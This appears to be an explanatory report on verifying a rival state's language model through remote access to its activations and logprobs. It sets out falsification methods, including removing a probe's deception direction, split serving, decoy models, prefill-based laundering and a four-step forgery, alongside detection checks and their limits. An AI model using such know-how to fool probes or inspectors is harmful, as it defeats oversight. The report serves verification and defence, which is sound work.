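# Detecting falsified or substituted activations from a rival's inference server

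## How an inspector reads a rival's model remotely, and how the readings can be false

A large language model's behaviour depends almost entirely on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Two states that distrust each other are therefore unlikely to exchange weights, even if both have promised to keep some dangerous ability out of their systems and each wants to check on the other.

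Remote inspection is a possible compromise. The inspected state keeps the weights on its own machines and lets a foreign inspector send prompts over a network. The server returns the model's answers and hidden states (also called activations), which are the vectors of numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

Answers alone are weak evidence, so an inspector would also want the hidden states. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) gives the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. The auditor can sample answers and look for pandering, but with access to the hidden states, they can also train a classifier to predict from those states whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, which it would need to do to pander to them.

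The rival runs the server, so it can return false hidden states. A hidden state is a list of a few thousand numbers, with no label to show which model produced it, or whether any model did.

### The interface, and why a state might offer it

With a simple inspection interface, the inspector sends a prompt and names some layers of the model. The server returns the text, the hidden state of each token (a word or piece of a word) at those layers, and the model's scores for each possible next token. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a working shared service of this kind, which runs researchers' experiments on the internals of models it hosts. Those models are open-weight, though, so anyone can download them and compare the service's results with their own.

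*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes a view of activations and token scores as "grey-box" access. This falls between black-box access, which allows only prompting, and white-box access, which adds gradients and the ability to change internal states. Grey-box access appeals to a state because it keeps the weights, so the inspector can learn something about the model but cannot run it, copy it or train it further.

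Remote access does not fully protect the rival's model. Charnock and colleagues warn that token scores can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that activations and gradients may help an outsider recover some of its parameters. So even an honest rival has good reason to expose fewer layers, return less precise numbers, and cap the number of queries. Each restriction leaves the inspector with less evidence, and a rival with something to hide would ask for the same ones.

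Inspectors could instead work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, such visits would probably allow freer access with less risk of leaks. But a state would have to let its rival's experts into the building.

No government or laboratory appears to have opened an interface of this kind to a foreign inspector. The closest case is Britain, an American ally, whose AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October 2026 that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not say how much access its scientists have to the models' internals.

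The access is also easy to lose. A month earlier, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. The institute's director also wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it was released.

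Actual rivals have less in place. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and to open a channel for incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel includes any means of verification. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Later that month, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) was still exploring the possibilities and limits of verification between the two countries.

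Charnock and colleagues find that companies often restrict even domestic evaluators to black-box access, and that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

### One token's path through the model

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, can illustrate what an inspector would read. When a user enters the prompt "The capital of France is", the software splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 128,256. The model looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for the last token, "is".

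That vector passes through 32 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, a feed-forward step transforms the result, and the model adds both contributions to the vector. The vector that leaves a layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. By the upper layers, the vector for "is" contains much more information about France and capitals than about the word "is".

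After the last layer comes a final normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size. If h is the last hidden state and g a learned list of 4,096 scaling factors, the normalized vector is

n = g × h / rms(h),

where rms(h) is the root mean square of the entries of h and the multiplication goes entry by entry. The unembedding matrix W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns n into logits, the raw scores for each possible next token:

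ℓ = W n.

Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total gives probabilities, whose logarithms are the logprobs. "Paris" should come out far ahead.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that most current serving software samples a token by adding a random number, scaled by a setting called temperature, to each logit and choosing the token with the largest sum. A fixed random seed makes the choice repeatable. At temperature zero, the software chooses the token with the largest logit, which is called greedy decoding. It then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

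Two features of this path matter to a would-be cheat. First, a token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a server can process a whole known text in a single pass, called prefill. Karvonen and colleagues put prefill's throughput at three to five times that of generating token by token. Second, only the last hidden state is just one normalization and one matrix away from the output. A vector from layer 15 must pass through seventeen more layers, and an inspector without their weights cannot trace how it leads to the output.

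### Five falsifications

The rival first declares the exact weights, numerical precision and settings of its model. The simplest lie is to substitute another model for the declared one and send its hidden states. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies companies that might sell access to Llama-3.1-405B but serve the 70B version. An inspector who reads hidden states would notice that swap at once, because the 405B model's vectors have 16,384 entries and the 70B model's have 8,192. A careful rival would substitute a model of the same shape, such as Llama-3-70B in place of its successor, Llama-3.1-70B.

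An edited copy is harder to detect. Suppose the rival fine-tunes the declared model (trains it a little further) so that it fails at planning cyberattacks, then connects the inspector to the result. Most of the weights barely change, but the model's behaviour can change a lot. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* cites work in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Storing the weights at lower precision (quantization) also produces an edited copy, though usually one of less interest to a state.

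With fabricated states, the returned vectors are not what any model computed for that prompt. The rival may invent them, replay them from a harmless prompt, or alter them on the way out. Say the inspector uses a probe, a simple classifier that measures how far a hidden state points along some direction u, and that this direction tracks deception. The server can compute the true vector h and send

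h − (h·u)u

instead, with u scaled to length one. The probe then reads exactly zero on every prompt. The model's answers do not change at all, since the server doctors only the copy that leaves the building.

In split serving, the rival runs the declared model for the inspector and a different one for other users, so everything the inspector receives is genuine. Cai and colleagues describe a commercial version in which the provider matches incoming prompts against known test questions and routes the matches to the advertised model. A state would not need to match prompts, because the inspector connects through a separate channel.

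A rival can use a declared decoy without making any false statement about the inspected model. For example, a ministry could declare last year's model and run it faithfully for the inspector while the country's military plans with a newer, undeclared one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists ensuring that the correct model is evaluated among the main difficulties of checking another country's systems. With split serving, an outsider can at least collect answers from a public service, but a decoy may not involve one.

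### How much of the model the inspector holds

What an inspector can do about any of this depends mostly on how many of the weights are within reach.

An inspector without the model's weights can only check whether the rival's data is consistent. The inspector can test whether the same prompt gives similar activation vectors on different days, whether the vectors fit the reported probabilities, and whether the inspected model resembles the public one. A rival who falsifies the data consistently may pass all of these checks.

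Having part of the weights would help the inspector, and the obvious part to request is the unembedding matrix with the scaling factors of the final normalization. For Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix holds about 525 million numbers, which is roughly a fifteenth of the model and about one gigabyte. With these weights the inspector can redo the last step of the computation, but still can't see the layers before it. The rival gives up fairly little, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* says that sharing a small subset of weights is unlikely to pose significant security risks.

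An inspector is in the strongest position with a trusted copy, meaning all the declared weights on machines the inspector has reason to trust. If the model is open-weight, the inspector can use their own computer. If the weights are secret, the copy would have to run somewhere like the mutually trusted data center that Scher and Thiergart discuss, which every party believes is secure enough to leak nothing. They say such a facility would be hard to achieve. The copy must also contain the right weights, so the rival should commit to the declared weights beforehand, for instance by publishing a weight hash, a short digest that changes if any bit of the file changes.

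An inspector with a trusted copy of the declared model can recompute the hidden states and compare them with those the server sent. This has a good chance of exposing substituted models, edited copies and fabricated states. Even a perfect comparison would not detect split serving or the declared decoy, because in both cases the inspector receives the declared model's states.

### Why honest runs disagree

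An honest rival and an honest inspector who run the same weights on the same prompt will usually get slightly different numbers, so the comparison can't require an exact match.

Computers round after every operation, so the order of additions can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format in which the next value above 1.0 is about 1.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum, 0.0043, is more than half the gap between 1.0 and 1.0078, so adding 1.0 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1.0 are added first, the result rounds back to 1.0, and it does so again when 0.0027 is added.

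Every entry of a hidden state comes out of sums with thousands of terms, and several things change their order:

- Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls this the largest source of variation. Chance need not enter into it: as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the computation can be deterministic for a given batch while the result still depends on which batch a request lands in.
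- Different chips use different routines. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications on three types of Nvidia processor, in 32-bit arithmetic. With the vendor's standard routines, none of the seven gave identical bits on all three. Where two chips disagreed, 88–99% of the output entries differed, by at most about five millionths of the output's scale.
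- Some models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to a few of them. Karvonen and colleagues note that the choice of expert can depend on other people's requests in the same batch, which is a bigger disturbance than rounding.

The differences start tiny but can grow as the model generates text. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked different words, and the two answers diverged from there. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 greedy runs of one large model on one input produced 80 different outputs. An inspector who wants to compare hidden states should therefore feed the same finished text through both copies. The inspector should also check that the prompts match, because the standard template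 of one Llama model inserts the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone made runs on different days diverge by up to 37.6%.

Engineers can remove much of this noise. SGLang, an open serving program from LMSYS, has a deterministic mode, and the routines of Cooper and colleagues gave identical bits on all three chips in every case they tried. Those routines cover the linear layers, where most of the arithmetic happens, but other code must handle attention and normalization.

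The rival thus partly controls the noise, and a dishonest rival benefits from more of it. The inspector has to tolerate whatever an honest server might produce, and a small edit can go undetected within that tolerance. When Karvonen and colleagues tested the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, one honest software setup's larger deviations from their reference were about as big as those of a setup whose working memory they had deliberately cut to 8 bits. An inspector could, and probably should, demand a deterministic mode as a condition of the agreement.

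A strict tolerance can lead to false accusations. Karvonen and colleagues report their detection results at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a hundred independent checks would have a 63% chance of accusing an honest rival at least once. A company can run the test again, but between hostile governments a single accusation may end the arrangement.

### Cheating to save money and cheating to conceal

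Most methods for checking a remote model come from commerce, where the suspect is a provider who charges for an expensive model and runs a cheap one. These methods assume that the provider's only motive is to save money. Karvonen and colleagues observe that a provider who serves a degraded model but still wants to return valid hidden states must also run the correct model, which eliminates the saving. This nearly solves the problem when the provider is a company.

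A state could easily afford to run a concealed model alongside the declared one. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so an inspection of ten million tokens would cost tens of dollars, and running a second model might double that. A frontier model would cost more, but hardly enough to deter a government. Prefill lowers the cost further. The concealed model writes the answer and the declared model reads it in one fast pass, so the inspector receives genuine hidden states for text that the declared model never wrote.

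A cheating provider and a cheating state also differ in how often they need to cheat. A provider saves money only by substituting on a good share of its traffic. Karvonen and colleagues can therefore recommend occasional random spot checks, because even a modest sample will reveal a systematic fault. A state may care about only a few subjects and answer everything else honestly. If it falsifies one prompt in ten thousand, a thousand random checks have less than a 10% chance of including a falsified one. The inspector would do better to check the subjects the rival most wants to hide, though the rival can guess which subjects will be checked.

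## Checking the last hidden state against the reported word probabilities

An inspector who has the unembedding matrix W and the scaling factors g can normalize the server's last hidden state h to get n, compute the logits W n, and compare them with the logprobs reported for the same token. If the rival altered h but not the reported logprobs, the computed logits will usually disagree with them.

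Logprobs differ from logits by a constant, so a small step comes first. The logprob of word i is

logprobᵢ = ℓᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ),

and the second term is the same for every word in the vocabulary. The inspector centres the logprobs, which means subtracting their average from each of them. The shared term cancels and leaves the logits minus their own average. Centring W n in the same way makes the two lists comparable.

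Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, applied this step to commercial services, which typically return logprobs for only the few most likely words. To get the rest, they boosted a handful of words at a time until they reached the top. They estimated that a full list would take about 25,000 requests for a vocabulary of 100,000. An inspector would do better to have the agreement require full lists, or at least a fixed sample of several thousand words, since centring works on any fixed subset.

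### A three-word example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words and a last hidden state of two numbers, with normalization left out for now. The rows of W are (1, 2) for "Paris", (1, −1) for "Lyon" and (−1, 0) for "cheese". If the state is (2, 1), the logit for "Paris" is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, and the logits for "Lyon" and "cheese" are 1 and −2. An honest server reports logprobs of −0.05, −3.05 and −6.05, or probabilities of about 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%.

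Now suppose the inspector's probe reads the second number of the state. The rival sets it to zero and sends (2, 0), along with the true logprobs.

| Centred values | Paris | Lyon | cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported logprobs | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Computed from the honest state (2, 1) | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Computed from the falsified state (2, 0) | 1.33 | 1.33 | −2.67 |

The falsified state would make "Paris" and "Lyon" equally likely, while the reported logprobs make "Paris" twenty times likelier.

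The rival can fix the mismatch by computing new logprobs from the falsified state (2, 0), which come to −0.70, −0.70 and −4.70 and pass the check. But these logprobs make Paris and Lyon equally likely, and the inspector can compare them with the text the model wrote, or with logprobs from a second channel such as a public service. The check therefore usually forces a rival who falsifies the last state to falsify the probabilities too.

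"Usually", because some changes to the state barely affect the probabilities. Moving n by an amount a along a direction u of length one moves the logits by a‖W u‖. If honest rounding can cause a disagreement of size τ, the inspector has to accept any change with

a < τ / ‖W u‖.

When W u is tiny, a can be large. A direction that tracks deception may have little effect on the next word, in which case the rival can alter h along it. The rival can also shrink h before sending it, because normalization removes the length. Dividing h by ten cuts every probe reading to a tenth without affecting the check, though an inspector might notice that the vectors are unusually short.

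### An inspector without the matrix

An inspector who has no weights at all can estimate W from the server's own data. Suppose the server returns the normalized state n. Each token position then gives a pair, n and a centred list of logprobs y, and for an honest server

y = V n,

where V is W with the average of each column subtracted. The inspector chooses the V that minimizes the sum of ‖y − V n‖² over some of the prompts (a least-squares fit) and uses it to predict y on the others.

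In the three-word model, two prompts are enough to find V. If the state (1, 0) comes with centred logprobs (0.67, 0.67, −1.33) and the state (0, 1) with (1.67, −1.33, −0.33), those two lists are the columns of V. A third prompt with state (2, 1) should then give twice the first list plus the second, which is (3, 0, −3). For Llama 3.1 8B, each word has 4,096 unknown weights, so the fit needs at least 4,096 token positions. Twenty prompts of 250 tokens would supply 5,000. With fewer than 4,096, the fit can match almost any numbers, even invented ones, so the test has to use prompts that were not used in the fit.

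This check exposes a rival who invents states or replays them from other prompts while reporting the true logprobs. It also exposes one who removes a direction from the states entirely, because the states then vary along one fewer dimension than the logprobs.

A consistent distortion gets through. Suppose the rival multiplies every state by the same invertible matrix A, chosen so that it shrinks the "deception" direction to a tenth and leaves the others alone. Since

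V n = (V A⁻¹)(A n),

the inspector fits V A⁻¹ in place of V, and every prediction comes out right. A probe brought from elsewhere reads a tenth of the true value. Collecting more outputs doesn't help. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, prove that outputs alone cannot determine a transformer's unembedding matrix exactly, because one can transform the hidden states and undo the transformation in W. An inspector who holds the real W catches the distortion at once.

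This weakens the rival's best reason for refusing to hand over W. If the server is honest, the inspector can already use several thousand states with full logprobs to work out V, which yields the same probabilities as W. Withholding W then protects very little beyond the rival's ability to distort what the server reports.

### Counting the dimensions of the output

The logprobs can reveal something even when the server sends no states. A list of 128,256 logits from Llama 3.1 8B comes from only 4,096 numbers, so the lists for all possible prompts fill a 4,096-dimensional subspace. In the three-word model, every honest set of logits satisfies

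Paris + 2 × Lyon + 3 × cheese = 0,

as 4 + 2 − 6 does. Someone who invents the logits (4, 1, 0) gets 6. (Centring uses up one dimension, which in so small a vocabulary leaves nothing to test. In a real one the loss is trivial.)

To find the dimension, the inspector collects outputs for more prompts than the model has hidden dimensions and computes the singular values of these outputs, which measure how far the data extends along each independent direction. For an honest server, these values should fall sharply after the declared hidden size. Carlini and colleagues recovered the hidden size of five of six open models to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because its states barely vary in about a dozen directions. They also measured five OpenAI models, and the company confirmed the sizes.

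Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added noise to the logits of a toy model with 64 hidden dimensions. The method still found the correct number of dimensions when the noise was as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise.

Stray outputs raise the dimension count. When Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096 and that faulty outputs had added the rest. An inspector could use this effect to detect substitution, because if a rival answers 100 out of 10,000 prompts from a model with a different unembedding matrix, those answers can raise the count by as much as 100.

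The hidden dimension is weak evidence of which model is running, however. Many models share the same one, and a rival can fake a larger one. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a dimension of 1,024 by adding small extra weights and feeding them random noise. The dimension also doesn't reveal quantization. Storing Llama 7B at 8 and 4 bits changed neither the dimension they recovered nor the number of queries they needed.

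The subspace identifies a model much more specifically than its dimension does. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia 70M, a small open model, and tried to write it as a combination of other outputs from each checkpoint in turn. The least-squares error was low for the checkpoint that had produced the output and high for all the others, including those saved just before and after it. They explain that if the logits change but the subspace doesn't, the provider has either changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model without changing W.

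In the second case, the rival serves an edited copy of the declared model. If the rival fine-tunes the model with W frozen, which is easy to do, the copy stays in the same subspace. *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2024) extends the comparison to models fine-tuned with methods that train few parameters, and reports that it still recognizes them. This suits an owner looking for stolen models, but an inspector wants a test that fails when anyone has changed the weights.

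### Outputs on an ellipse

Anyone who collects enough outputs can work out a model's subspace and produce new outputs inside it. Normalization adds a constraint that is much harder for outsiders to satisfy. Dividing h by its root mean square gives a vector of fixed length, so all such vectors lie on a sphere. For Llama 3.1 8B, where h has 4,096 entries, that length is 64, the square root of 4,096. Multiplying by g and W stretches and rotates the sphere, so the logits lie on a high-dimensional ellipse.

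Give the three-word model a normalization that sets every state to length √5, the length of (2, 1). Its two numbers then satisfy n₁² + n₂² = 5. The rows of W give n₁ = −c and n₂ = (p + c)/2, where p and c are the logits of "Paris" and "cheese". Every honest output therefore satisfies

c² + (p + c)²/4 = 5.

For the honest logits, p = 4 and c = −2, so the left side is 4 + 1 = 5. If the rival sends (2, 0) and recomputes everything, p = 2 and c = −2, so the left side is 4 and the output is off the ellipse.

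Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, tested this on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. To make the test hard, they moved each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces, keeping the probabilities of shared words as close as possible, so that only the ellipse could tell the models apart. They then undid the stretching and measured how far each vector's length was from the expected length. This error was always smallest for the model that had produced the output, by several orders of magnitude. They could even tell Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint.

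The method needs only one token's output and the parameters of the final layers, not the prompt or the rest of the model. If the server returns fewer logprobs than the model has hidden dimensions, outputs from the real model can fall anywhere inside a flattened ellipse, and the inspector can rule out only outputs that fall outside it. A constant temperature interferes less with the check, because it puts every output at the same distance from the ellipse.

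The ellipse adds little when an inspector receives the last state along with the logprobs, because computing W n directly is a stricter test. It is more useful when the inspector receives only probabilities, for example from the rival's public service.

Finlayson and colleagues also estimated what it would cost an outside forger to learn the ellipse from a model's outputs. An ellipse in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, so the forger needs at least that many outputs. The prices below are OpenAI's from September 2025.

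| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Cost of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | about $1,000 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | about $150,000 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | about $16.5 million |

A state could pay any of these sums. The bigger obstacle is the time needed to fit the ellipse, which grows with the sixth power of the hidden size d, so doubling d multiplies the time by 64. The researchers timed the fit for up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors and extrapolated to thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they advised readers to treat the estimate skeptically. They know of no faster method but cannot rule one out.

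A forger can also avoid the fitting by saving genuine outputs and splicing them together so that their top words form a chosen text. Each output is on the ellipse, although the model never wrote the sequence. As a defence, Finlayson and colleagues suggest training a second model to reconstruct the preceding text from each set of logprobs, which should reveal that the outputs don't come from a single sequence.

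### Token rankings

A rival who considers logprobs too revealing might report only the order of the words, from most to least likely. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that this order can also identify a model. With 7 words and 3 hidden dimensions, a random matrix W could produce only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders. In a real model the share is extremely small, so another model almost certainly can't produce the same order.

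The inspector tests an order by looking for a vector x such that W x sorts the words that way. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that software solves efficiently. Finlayson and colleagues took 100 full rankings from a checkpoint of Pythia 70M and found that, of the models they tested, only that checkpoint could produce them. After one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of the 100. A partial ranking can be enough to tell two models apart. Olmo 3 8B Instruct could not reproduce the order of the top 2,481 words in a ranking from Olmo 3 8B, the model it was derived from. Each such problem took two to three minutes to solve.

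Despite that sensitivity, the linear program can miss edited copies because the only weights it contains are W. A rival who freezes W and retrains everything else would still produce possible rankings.

Rounding could make an honest server fail this check. The bfloat16 format has only 128 distinct values between 8 and 16, so a server that computes logits in that format will leave thousands of words tied and put them in an arbitrary order, which W may be unable to produce. An inspector who demanded full rankings would therefore also have to demand more precise logits.

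In the title, "unforgeable" refers to the task of building a matrix that can produce the same rankings as a model, using the model's rankings but not its weights. Finlayson and colleagues prove that this task is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. When they tried it with a matrix of 128 words and 64 dimensions, fitting more than 50 rankings generally failed. With 48 rankings, three out of five attempts succeeded, but none of the resulting matrices could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and they say they do not know how hard the average case is.

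A cheat needs only one false output that passes the check, not a whole forged matrix. Finlayson and colleagues say it is still an open question whether an outsider can forge single outputs, for both rankings and ellipses. They add that the 2025 paper demonstrated resistance only to forged parameters and speculated about outputs.

### A rival who has the parameters

All these estimates of difficulty are for a forger who lacks the model's parameters, which is how Finlayson and colleagues define forgery. They compare the ellipse to a secret key that a sender and a receiver share so that the receiver can tell whether a message is authentic. In their example, a model provider gives its ellipse to a trusted third party, who can later determine whether a harmful answer came from that provider's model. Such a key protects both sides against outsiders, but it doesn't protect the receiver against the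 sender, who can sign any message.

In a remote inspection, the rival is the sender. It has W and g, so forging an output takes four steps:

1. Pick any vector of d numbers, with whatever the inspector's probe measures set to a harmless value.
2. Rescale it to the length that normalization would give.
3. Multiply by g and then by W to get logits.
4. Convert these to logprobs and send them with the vector.

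The result satisfies the linear relation exactly and lies in the right subspace and on the right ellipse. Its ranking is also possible, because W produced it. In the three-word model, the rival whose (2, 0) was off the ellipse sends (√5, 0) instead. For Llama 3.1 8B, the procedure takes about 525 million multiplications, a fraction of what the model needs for a single token. The 2026 hardness proof does not prevent this, because the rival never has to search for a matrix.

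A rival can pass this check by using prefill to run the declared model over a concealed model's answer. The hidden states and logprobs will agree because both come from the declared model. The inspector would then have to check whether sampling from those probabilities could have produced that text.

Holding W lets the inspector catch careless mistakes. A rival will fail the check immediately if it runs a substitute model with a different unembedding matrix and sends that model's states and logprobs unchanged, or if it edits the outgoing states without updating the logprobs to match. A commercial provider might well make these mistakes, but a government that has planned the deception probably won't.

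### Altered states in the middle layers

Even a genuine last hidden state is little evidence that the activations reported for earlier layers are genuine. Suppose the inspector's probe reads layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. The rival runs the declared model, removes the deception direction from its copy of the layer-15 state, and sends the altered copy with the true last state and true logprobs. The inspector computes W n and finds perfect agreement with the logprobs, because the check doesn't use the reported layer-15 state. Since the logprobs are genuine, comparing them with those from a public service would also show no discrepancy.

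The inspector also couldn't work backwards from the outputs to what layer 15 must have contained. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond the last layer, because the earlier layers are nonlinear. Khilar argues that the obstacle is a lack of information. In a toy model with one nonlinear layer below the last, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in that layer's first matrix could change without affecting any output, because the inputs never used them. Adding a pair of neurons that cancelled each other out also left every output unchanged. The toy model is far simpler than a transformer, but it shows how different internal computations can produce identical probabilities.

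To catch the altered layer-15 state, the inspector would have to check one layer's state against the next, which requires the weights between them.

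## Comparing the inspected model with answers from the public API

A rival who uses split serving passes every check on the inspection interface, because everything the inspector receives there is genuine. If the rival sells the model to the public, the inspector can open accounts that the rival can't trace, send the public service the same prompts that go to the inspection interface, and compare the answers.

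The inspector should send each prompt to the inspection interface and the public API at about the same time. If the inspection interface gets the prompt first, the rival can store it, wait for it to appear on the public API, and use the declared model to answer that one request. If the public API gets it first, the rival can look up its public answer and give the inspector a similar one.

A public service usually returns only text, sometimes with a few logprobs, so the inspector can compare outputs but not hidden states. The inspector has to compare whole sets of answers rather than match them word for word. Most services sample at a temperature above zero, so one model gives different answers to the same prompt. Answers can differ even with greedy decoding. Cai and colleagues put 100 prompts to commercial services running Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the answers never exactly matched those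 from their own copies.

### Similarity within and between the channels

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from both sources. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to refute, is that both sources draw answers from the same distribution. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

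MMD = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

Suppose two 50-token answers from the same channel agree at nine positions on average, while answers from different channels agree at seven. The statistic is 9 + 9 − 2 × 7 = 4. If one model produced both sets, the statistic should be close to zero. To test whether 4 could be due to chance, the inspector shuffles the answers between the two sets, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a statistic of 4 or more, the inspector rejects the null hypothesis that one model produced both sets.

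Gao and colleagues tried this kind of comparison on five models, using 25 snippets of Wikipedia text as prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. It had much less power to tell 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 samples. After a single pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when they had trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text. This could help an inspector, because a fine-tuned copy served to the public may answer even harmless prompts differently from the inspected model. A careful rival might train the copy to match the original on ordinary text, but they did not test this countermeasure.

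"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints (a single model as served by a single provider) for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11 as differing from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is a distance, so it also measured the size of each difference. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were.

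### One public answer per prompt

Asking a public service the same question ten times might attract attention. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that asks the service each question once and draws 100 answers to it from a reference copy of the model. Each answer is scored by finding each token's rank among the reference model's likely next tokens and averaging the logarithms of the ranks, so an answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero.

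For each prompt, let r be the share of reference answers that score below the public answer, with ties broken at random. If the public service runs the reference model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and this is the null hypothesis. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the values depart from an even spread. With n prompts and the values sorted from r₁ to rₙ, the statistic is

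ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

With four prompts, evenly spaced values of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 make the sum zero and ω² about 0.02. A substitute that often picks words to which the reference model assigns low probability might give 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, for an ω² of about 0.61. An honest service would produce a value that high less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and cut the answers off at 30 tokens. They replaced varying shares of the public answers, from none to all, and averaged the test's statistical power over those shares. A test that could not detect substitutions would still average about 0.05 because of false alarms.

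| What the service ran instead | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma or Mistral with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

The rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 samples within the first pass through the data. Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider who knows the method and reroutes the prompts most likely to give unusual ranks.

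In a remote inspection, the inspector can use the inspection interface in place of the reference copy. The inspector draws the 100 answers from the interface, then submits the public answer as text and reads the ranks from the returned logprobs. But the rival does the scoring, and could score those texts with whichever model makes them look normal. An inspector with a trusted copy can score the texts independently.

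Karvonen and colleagues point out that the MMD and rank tests check only whether the answers fit a distribution. Neither test checks whether a particular token is the one that a shared random seed would have selected.

### Methods that failed in the 2025 audit study

Cai and colleagues tested several methods for detecting a provider who quantizes the model or mixes in answers from a substitute. They trained classifiers to tell a full-precision model from its 8-bit version, using 10,000 answers from each. The classifiers were right 49–52% of the time, which is about chance, although an earlier study had used the same setup to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

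Asking the model what it is worked no better. The models named their family and developer but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. An instruction such as "You are LLaMA" usually made a different model claim to be Llama. Reducing precision also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

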